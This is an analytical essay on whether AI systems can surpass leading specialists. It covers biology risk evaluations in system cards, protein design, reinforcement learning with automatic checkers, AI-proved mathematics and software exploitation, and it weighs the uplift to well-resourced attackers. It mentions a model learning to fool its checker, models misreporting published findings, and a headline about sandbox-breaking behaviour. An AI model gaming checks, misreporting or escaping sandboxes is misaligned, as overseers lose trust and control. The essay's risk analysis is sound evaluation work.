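The hard part is knowing which connections are worth pursuing. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) automatically ranked possible connections for Raynaud's syndrome by how many related topics they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. A researcher testing one idea a week from the top of the list would have taken almost 20 years to reach it. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th on the migraine list.

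Language models can judge ideas by their meaning rather than by counting shared topics. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked them to predict the main idea of a later paper that combined the two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, did about as well as a small open model that averaged 4.75 out of 10, a score at which predictions get the topic right but miss the core contribution. After training by trial and reward on this one task, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro and also improved in fields its training did not include.

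The ability to combine ideas therefore seems to depend on more than model size, and developers can train it cheaply. The scores don't show how many good ideas the models had, because a model that proposed a different but equally good idea would get a low mark. The test was easier than Swanson's problem in one respect, since He-Yueya and colleagues had already picked the right pair of papers.

New ideas also come mixed with false ones. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) explain this with an old statistical rule. If 10 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 10%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how much remains unseen. A model that has learned this pattern will make some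 statements it never read, and some of those will be wrong. If a share γ of its plausible new statements is true, it makes γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. It therefore makes one discovery for every falsehood if half of those statements are true, and one for every nine falsehoods if a tenth are true.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the share of a model's statements that can be discoveries. Without the terms for the model's errors and for limited data, the limit is β × μ, where μ is the share of training examples that appear only once and β is the highest chance that any plausible new statement is true. If μ is 20% and β is 50%, the limit is 10%.

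Researchers tested the theory by training two open models on a database of known materials and asking them for the exact formulas of materials added later. The models found more of these when more of their training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once. In a related test, correct and false proposals increased together. A model trained for the same kind of discovery in genomics, but not on materials, did far worse at finding materials. Adding genomics data to materials data helped a little. This suggests that knowledge of other fields can supplement, but not replace, knowledge of the field where the answer lies.

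### Breadth across fields

Breadth helps more directly when a task needs several skills at once. Suppose a task needs five skills and fails if any one of them fails. A specialist has a 0.9 chance of success in one skill and 0.3 in each of the others, while an AI system has 0.6 in all five. If success in each skill is independent and a team always uses its best member for each skill, the chances of completing the task are as follows.

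| Who attempts the task | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.9 × 0.3^4 | 0.7% |
| Two specialists in different skills | 0.9^2 × 0.3^3 | 2.2% |
| Three specialists | 0.9^3 × 0.3^2 | 6.6% |
| The AI system | 0.6^5 | 7.8% |
| One specialist with the AI system | 0.9 × 0.6^4 | 11.7% |
| Four specialists | 0.9^4 × 0.3 | 19.7% |
| Five specialists | 0.9^5 | 59.0% |

The system is worse than a specialist at the specialist's own skill, but over ten times as likely to complete the whole task. It is also more likely to succeed than a team of three, but a full team of five is almost eight times as likely to succeed as the system.

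The smallest groups therefore gain the most from breadth. The system makes a lone specialist 16 times as likely to succeed and a team of four twice as likely, but it doesn't help a team of five that already has someone better than the system at every skill. This benefits groups that, as Sandbrink noted, have to stay small to keep a secret.

A well-funded team is more likely to be missing one rare skill. If a team of four lacks only the fifth skill, a system that reaches 0.6 in that skill raises the chance of success from 19.7% to 39.4%, and a system that reaches 0.9 raises it to 59%. This scarce-expert substitution requires depth in one field rather than breadth across many. An interpolative system can provide that depth only if the scarce experts, or others who together know the same things, have written down enough of what they know.

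Real teams also face risks that the table leaves out. Five people form ten pairs, and any pair might quarrel, misunderstand each other or leak the plan. If each pair had a 5% chance of ruining the project, the team's chance of success would fall from 59% to 35%. The risk per pair would have to reach about 18% to bring the team down to the AI system's chance of success.

The figure for the AI system is probably too generous, because it assumes that someone can carry out its instructions perfectly, which the beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial could not. Treating skills as independent also understates the ability of many real specialists, since people who are good at one laboratory skill tend to be good at others. Breadth would still help a lone specialist, but by less than a factor of 16.

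### What recombination cannot supply

Averaging and selection don't remove errors that all the sources share. Suppose the 11 judges share misconceptions that make them all wrong on 20% of questions, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 80% of the time rather than 92%, and adding a thousand more judges with the same misconceptions would make almost no difference. Averaging and selection also don't supply knowledge that all the sources omit, such as unwritten laboratory know-how.

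Combining facts can sometimes expose a shared error. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* lists the hidden refutation as one form of undiscovered public knowledge, where published evidence contradicts a belief and nobody has noticed. A system that reads every field could find such evidence, but it would then have to give one obscure paper more weight than a hundred familiar ones instead of adopting the majority view.

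A system that only recombines what it has learned can't supply a measurement nobody has made, unless the result follows from what people already know. It can calculate the path of a new satellite because established laws determine it. But if everything on record fits equally well with a new compound lasting an hour or a year, the system has the same information in either case, so even a more intelligent one could only guess and would be right half the time on average.

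These gaps multiply in a long project. If a design depends on ten independent unknowns, each with two equally likely answers, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 1,024. If each unknown takes one experiment to settle, ten experiments are enough. Swanson's fish-oil idea likewise remained a hypothesis until doctors tested it on patients. An AI system trained by trial and checking can get some results of its own, but it is then doing more than recombining what it has learned.

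Users can also do the experiments themselves. A group with a good laboratory could test the most promising combinations an interpolative system proposes and report the results back to it. A lone attacker could do this only slowly, and most would probably give up within a few months. The lack of measurements therefore protects much better against lone attackers than against states and other well-equipped groups, which are also the most likely to attempt a novel weapon.

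## Whether AI matches or passes the best specialists in biology

A well-equipped group can run its own experiments, but it still needs someone who knows which ones are worth running. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to mark the point at which an AI model could fill that role. The company tests its strongest models for this before release and publishes the results in a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Most of the public evidence on how AI compares with leading biologists is in the cards for three models released in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 (June), Mythos 5.1 (September) and Mythos 5.2 (November).

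Comparing AI with the best specialists in biology is difficult. A faulty computer program may crash within seconds, but a biological design can take weeks of laboratory work to test, and no responsible evaluator would build a novel weapon to test a plan for one. Evaluators mostly ask experts to grade written plans, or set problems whose answers are already known from laboratory measurements.

### Generalists and specialists with the same model

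The tests of Mythos 5.1 included a harmless planning exercise. Anthropic and a partner firm, Frontier Design Group, gave five biologists with doctorates 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease that resists an advanced treatment. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each worked with an expert in using language models.

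The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. The specialists' remaining advantage was attention to detail. For example, they noticed that several resistance genes involved a trade-off because they acted on connected pathways, a point the model's output had not included.

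Generalists had done even better with Mythos 5 in June. Six biologists worked on the same problem, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic describes two of the specialists as world-leading experts, one on the type of disease and the other on resistance to it. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

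The samples are very small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two of six places 20% of the time. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second in September, that would not have clearly shown that specialists were better, because it would happen by chance one time in ten. Together, the exercises are reasonable evidence against a large gap between the groups, but they can't rule out a small one.

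The result is hard to interpret because every team used the model. The model may have supplied what the generalists lacked, but the task may also have needed little specialist knowledge, or the model may have contributed so much to every plan that the plans all came out alike. Seven of nine participants in September considered the task impossible without the model, which fits any of these explanations. A group of specialists working without AI would have helped distinguish between the explanations.

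In one respect, though, the exercise was stricter than CB-2 requires. A substitute for a specialist only has to match that specialist working alone, and a generalist with AI who matches a specialist with AI could normally do that too.

### An unpublished puzzle

A test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gives a more objective score. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, but no explanation of what the number measures. It then has to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences whose numbers should be as high as possible. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in exactly the right order and around 0 if it guesses. The sequences are unpublished, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

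Dyno has given this test to 57 people since 2018, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, with up to two hours of computing each. It scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants at prediction and above the 75th at design. One of its attempts beat the best human at prediction, and one of Mythos 5's attempts had beaten the best human at design.

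A single winning attempt isn't remarkable, because even if the model were no better than the test-takers, the best of its eight attempts would beat all 57 of them about 12% of the time. The 90th-percentile result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers on the US job market at this kind of task, which seems fair. But someone who does well on a three-hour test for job candidates isn't necessarily one of the few hundred world-leading specialists that CB-2 concerns.

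Mythos 5.1 also made good use of feedback, improving on every measure when researchers gave it eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts and 24 hours instead of two. A team with its own laboratory could give it similar feedback.

In Dyno's other test, models had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Gene therapies use this shell to deliver DNA. By reasoning alone, without training examples, Mythos 5.1 beat a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. No human has taken this test for comparison. In some versions of the test, the researchers supplied training data from a different variety of the virus, which could mislead if used carelessly. Several earlier models did worse with these data than without them, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5's performance held steady, and took this as a sign of better scientific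 judgement.

### What experts thought of the models

Experts who tried to plan attacks with the models were less impressed. They rated Mythos 5.1's uplift from 0 to 4, and the biologists' median score was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 means that its advice is like that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means that it offers rare, crucial insights that few experts could provide. The biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

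A median of 2 is compatible with generalists catching up with specialists in the crop exercise. The lower steps of the scale partly measure how much an expert gains, and an expert gains less than a generalist from a model that knows what experts know. That score is harder to reconcile with a model that is better than the experts, because they would presumably have noticed some ideas they could not have had themselves.

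Both experts and generalists reported that the model kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request. Its first plans were too optimistic. It readily revised them when a user objected, so users who knew enough to object caught errors that others left in. Reviewers found guessed quantities and errors of a factor of ten or more. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a novel threat. The model contributed much of the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to rely on their own expertise to ask useful questions.

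A trial with Mythos 5 had a similar outcome. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all five chose the same broad class of weapon, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

### Mythos 5.2

The November evaluation used different tasks, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. In passages of the card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 in the rare earths task said they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model. Graders thought reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

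But no report from these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model can save people weeks of work on a plan that still wouldn't succeed. The best report overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which is weak evidence that specialist knowledge still helps.

The 15 working days can't be compared with the average estimate of 72.5 for Mythos 5 because the tasks were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the models are getting worse. The low feasibility scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what the world's best specialists would score in 16 hours. A model that scores a 3 has matched them if they would also get a 3, but is far behind if they would get an 8.

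Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at literature review and computational analysis but made frequent, subtle errors of judgement. It cited papers that were only superficially related to the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model and the tools it had to use.

### Why Anthropic held that CB-2 was not crossed

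Anthropic called the June decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border of the threshold. The company thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve the team's chances of developing a novel weapon.

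None of this was enough, because CB-2 concerns replacing a leading specialist over the whole project. A model could double a team's chance of success without replacing such a specialist.

Mythos 5 rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic considered these two weaknesses the most disqualifying. The model sometimes noticed a flaw in a request but carried it out anyway, and it underestimated how errors accumulate over many steps. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreported the findings of published studies and gave estimates without appropriate caution. It also produced plans that ignored limits such as the space and staff available. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of these weaknesses, according to Anthropic's card of 22 September.

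The company also relied on its more general experience that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, particularly in software, and that getting the best scientific results from a model still takes a skilled user. These are sensible reasons for caution about test scores. But the attackers CB-2 covers have money and skilled staff, so they are better placed than most users to get those results.

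Anthropic could not run laboratory tests on any of the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced in these evaluations. The verdict is therefore uncertain, because the graders may have overestimated or underestimated how well the designs would work.

### Criticisms of the verdicts

The critics mostly agree with the conclusion but object to how Anthropic reached it. In its review of the 5.1 decision, MCNAIR considers it unlikely that the model crosses CB-2. But the decision depends heavily on the opinions of what may be fewer than ten experts, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. With ratings this varied, replacing one or two people could change the result.

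MCNAIR also suspects that the RNA test understates what the model can do. Each attempt was limited to a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), which cost $50 for the version of the model on general sale, while MCNAIR puts the pay of comparable scientists at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The objection is a good one, even though equal spending may not be the right standard, because a state would be unlikely to stop at $50. Anthropic could show how the score changes as the budget grows, as MCNAIR recommends.

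The lack of outside assessment worried MCNAIR most. Outside groups had reviewed Mythos 5.1 for other risks, but Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. Frontier Design Group did, however, take part in the crop exercise and interpret its results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Frontier Design, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, all tested the next model before release. But MCNAIR was asking for an assessor who could see all the unpublished evidence and publish a verdict on it, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

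Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross CB-2, but asks what score would have changed the decision. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic judges whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would identify in advance the model that does cross it.

In the June exercise, generalists with the model beat world-leading specialists on one task with six teams. Before the exercise, such a result would have been an obvious example of evidence that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called it the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability but decided that other evidence outweighed it. That decision may well have been right, but evaluators who haven't said in advance what result would meet the threshold can always find a weakness to justify placing a model below it.

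The computational tests have two thresholds set in advance, the 75th percentile of human participants and the best human score. But Anthropic treats passing these tests as necessary rather than sufficient, so a pass doesn't settle the question, and it would be hard to find a single score that did. It might be more realistic to specify in advance how many different tasks generalists with AI would have to do as well as leading specialists without it.

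Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2, so the threshold matters less in practice than it seems to. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies make many decisions in a grey area below the threshold. It proposes warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks, so that a model that greatly helps experts without replacing them would trigger a defined response.

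### Protein designs that worked in the laboratory

Researchers can test AI designs in the laboratory when the purpose is medical. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a study in which its general-purpose GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers at the biotechnology company Onava then made the proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 designed proteins that attached to five targets.

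| What GPT-6.2 designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for known small proteins, three targets | 189 | 109 | 58% |
| Sequences for three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New versions of fragments from five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

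The work in the first row comes closest to designing something new, but it is also where GPT-6.2 had the most help. A specialised model supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and others helped choose which candidates to make, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* acknowledges. More than half of the 35 successes were for a single target, and only one was for the hardest target.

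The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 11% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. GPT-6.2 looks worse on this comparison than the tools experts already have, but OpenAI notes that success rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding.

In computer tests, an unreleased OpenAI model did better than RFdiffusion at designing proteins around a required structure, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the criteria compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. But it was very poor at predicting how a whole protein folds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.38 and the specialised program ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明*.

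This is good evidence that a general model can take over some work that used to require specialised tools and people who knew how to use them, but it isn't evidence that AI can design proteins those people couldn't. Also, a protein that binds to its target may still do nothing useful.

It is unclear how much the models' results depend on memory. For one unpublished shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, which simple copying can't easily explain. The success rate for unpublished shapes was far below the average for known ones, which may point to memory. But success rates for known proteins ranged from 14% for one target to 85% for another, so the unpublished shapes may have been difficult. HeadTopics relays a concern from the journal Nature that outsiders can't easily separate memory from generalisation, because OpenAI hasn't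 disclosed the biological data it used for training.

### Is this only recombination?

In both the June and September cards, Anthropic wrote that the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced anything reviewers considered genuinely new. This is much like what we would expect from a system that interpolates from its training data. Such a system would be excellent at reviewing literature and connecting fields, and would help generalists more than specialists. It would also tend to give the most common answer in its data, which might explain why so many users got the same design.

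The RNA puzzle doesn't refute this reading. The data were new, but the methods for analysing such data are in textbooks, and a system could do very well by choosing and combining them skilfully. The protein designs are harder to classify. Every protein is a combination of the same 20 or so building blocks, so whether a new one counts as recombination depends on the size of the pieces being recombined.

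However, there is evidence that these models can go further. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of whole virus shells of the kind used in gene therapy, and its predictions were accurate for 28 of the 34 shells it attempted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same underlying model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. One of these may have required long calculation more than originality, because physicists had begun the calculation in 2003 and abandoned it as too laborious. Still, a model that gets new results in physics and computational biology is probably capable of new ideas in the rest of biology.

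An inventive model with poor judgement could look uninventive. Suppose it produces 20 unpublished ideas, only one of them good, and a team has time to pursue one. If the team chooses at random, it has a 5% chance of picking the good idea. If an expert first discards 15 of the 19 bad ideas, the chance rises to 20%. There are hints of this in the evaluations, where participants had to use their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation when the model did go beyond the literature.

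Poor use probably explains part of the result too, since better prompts and software reduced some of the failures. But the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained even after persistent effort, which suggests that poor use was not the only cause. The experts who rated Mythos 5.1 also used an early version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model.

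The graders may also undervalue new ideas. Without a laboratory, they can judge an idea only by how plausible it sounds, which favours ideas close to what they already know. Nobody counted how many new ideas human specialists have in 16 hours, and the number may be very small.

Poor judgement seems the most likely main explanation, followed by missing knowledge, though the evidence is too limited for much confidence. A better experiment would mix the model's ideas for a harmless problem with those of leading specialists, hide their source, and test a sample of both in the laboratory. If the model's ideas succeeded as often as the specialists' but it ranked them no better than chance, the problem would be its judgement.

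The answer affects how much protection the weakness offers. A team that already has good biologists can supply some of the missing judgement and learn to use the model better. It is harder for the team to supply unwritten knowledge that only a few hundred people have.

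## How search with automatic checking goes past the best experts

Poor judgement matters much less when a computer can test every idea a model produces. In mathematics and computer security, such tests are often quick and cheap, and in 2026 AI systems solved problems in both fields that the best human experts had failed to solve.

### Many tries instead of one good one

A model makes many attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker keeps those that work. Developers then train the model to make attempts like the successful ones more often, and repeat the process, usually with harder problems.

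The formula for many independent attackers also applies to many independent attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that has the right idea once in a thousand tries therefore has a 95% chance of finding it in 3,000 tries and an over 99% chance in 5,000. A human expert might have the same idea once in 50 serious attempts, which makes the expert 20 times as good per attempt. But an expert who has time for only ten attempts has an 18% chance of finding it, compared with the model's 95% in 3,000 tries.

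Real attempts are less varied than this assumes. The biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it kept returning to the same design, and trying 3,000 versions of one idea is only slightly more likely to succeed than trying one. If there is a 50% chance that a model can't come up with the right idea, more tries can't raise its chance of success above 50%.

The method also fails when checking is slow. At one second per check, a computer gets through 3,000 attempts in 50 minutes. If each check takes two weeks of lab work, the same 3,000 attempts would take 115 years at one laboratory bench. A state could afford the hundred benches needed to finish in a little over a year, but a lone attacker could not.

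Wrong answers from the checker can be worse than slow ones. Suppose about three of 3,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts those three along with 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 30 wrong attempts, so only one in 11 accepted attempts works. A second, independent checker with the same error rate would leave about ten right answers for every wrong one. Rejecting good attempts does less damage, because a checker that rejects half of them only doubles the number of tries needed.

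Training makes a bad checker more harmful. If an attempt is ten times as likely to fool the checker as to solve the problem, most rewarded attempts will have fooled it, and the model will learn to produce more of those. Even a perfect checker can approve the wrong thing. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers' AI agents submit proofs for a computer to check. Some of the proofs were valid but proved something else, because someone had stated the problem incorrectly.

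Checking helps most when it works on parts of a solution. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries. If the checker can test each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Anthropic's Prove2Me system works in a similar way. Claude posts each theorem it needs as a separate card, and the system adds a proof to the card once it has accepted one. A project that began in August 2026 produced a proof containing 29,511 theorems.

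### Does the training add abilities?

Developers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. This training could teach the model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it could only make the model more reliable at finding answers it already gave occasionally.

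Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, rather than teaching it to solve new problems. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with dozens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

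Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 80% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 48 on average and the base model solves 5. With 100 tries per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves about 99. Yue and colleagues observed a similar pattern during training, as a model's first-try success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems it could solve in 256 tries fell.

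Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level questions it rarely solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its own base model, however many tries each had.

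If this result holds generally, checking adds no new pieces to what a model learned from people. But the comparison depends on how many tries the models get. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program typing at random would produce any correct answer given an astronomical number of tries. A model that finds an answer once in a billion tries can't find it in practice, and training that raised this to one in ten would give it a new ability in any sense that matters for danger.

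The distinction becomes even less useful for long pieces of work. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, the chance of a complete proof is about 1 in 10^46. At 99% per step it is about 1 in 23,000, and at 99.9% it is 37%. Training that only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do would take it from almost never completing the proof to completing it in more than a third of attempts.

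*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that training can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, which normally means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This should help because training needs successful attempts to reward. Yue and colleagues trained some of their models with eight attempts per problem. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is less than 1%. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 34%.

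The 2025 experiments also used fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. In Go, where the rules determine the winner, programs trained with reinforcement learning discovered new strategies and surpassed human players. The language models trained this way in 2025 may have been limited more by too little reinforcement learning than by the method itself.

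### Mathematics

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check a complete proof. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or model writes every step in a form that a small program called a kernel can verify. The kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of anyone's opinion of the idea.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 had fallen, mostly to AI or to people using it. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

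A large share of these results came from one release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with the company's public models, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9%. OpenAI has not published which problems the model failed on, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), so it is hard to see what the failures had in common.

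The release also shows the value of a reliable checker. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*.

#### Counterexamples and proofs

Sceptics could once explain AI's successes as brute-force search for counterexamples. In July, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed, by finding a formula that violates it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that the result revealed essentially nothing, because there are many formulas and machines are good at going through them.

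That explanation doesn't fit the later results. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release they made up 21%. A proof that something holds in every case can't come from testing cases one at a time, so the model has to search among arguments.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

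The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on the centre line of a strip. In August, Claude failed to prove it, but found a new result about the same function while trying. OpenAI's October release ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a complete proof, 17 million lines long in Lean, that he had found with Claude.

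The proof took about a day to check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers confirmed that Lean's standard statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly this statement, and that every step is valid. They used several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. This is close to the ideal case, in which the chance of accepting a wrong answer is practically zero.

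Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check and began a readable account for mathematicians. Two days after the announcement, the account was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove. Mathematicians care a great deal about understanding why a proof works, but an attacker wouldn't need to understand why an attack works in order to use it.

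Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. However, the proof isn't clear evidence of a result beyond human reach, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a draft proof of some 900 pages without AI, though it still had gaps. The range of the 2026 results is stronger evidence than this one proof, since no human mathematician works at this level in so many areas.

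#### Results that bear on security

Some of the new mathematics concerns problems thought to be hard for computers, which matters because encryption relies on such problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n^2 steps, and for decades computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted this with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

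A result can go beyond what any expert in a field has achieved without making anyone more dangerous. The practical gain here is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method added no overhead. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

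Results about lattice cryptography come closer to a real danger. This kind of cryptography protects information with hard math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because it should resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. Three support the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with problem size than it would in an exponential attack.

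The attack doesn't break the two main US standards, according to a panel of cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. An attacker would also need a quantum computer of a kind that nobody is known to have.

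Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that, in the same week, US security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that these warnings concerned separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The Washington Post attributed them to an AI breakthrough, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page, which repeats the story, labels it a rumour. If the story is true, AI has already raised the ceiling of capability in a field where a proof can be turned into an attack without laboratory work.

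### Flaws in software

Finding a security flaw is like proving a theorem in that a computer can often confirm the answer. An attacker or defender with a copy of a program can test one idea after another on it without anyone else noticing.

AI improved very quickly at hacking well-protected systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company's best model could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Eight weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

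Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives scores on two tests. One measures how many flaws the model finds again out of 1,829 that researchers had already published. The other is the CyScenarioBench benchmark.

| Model | Published flaws found again | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 76.3% |
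| GPT-6 Cyber | Not reported | 61% (different tasks) |

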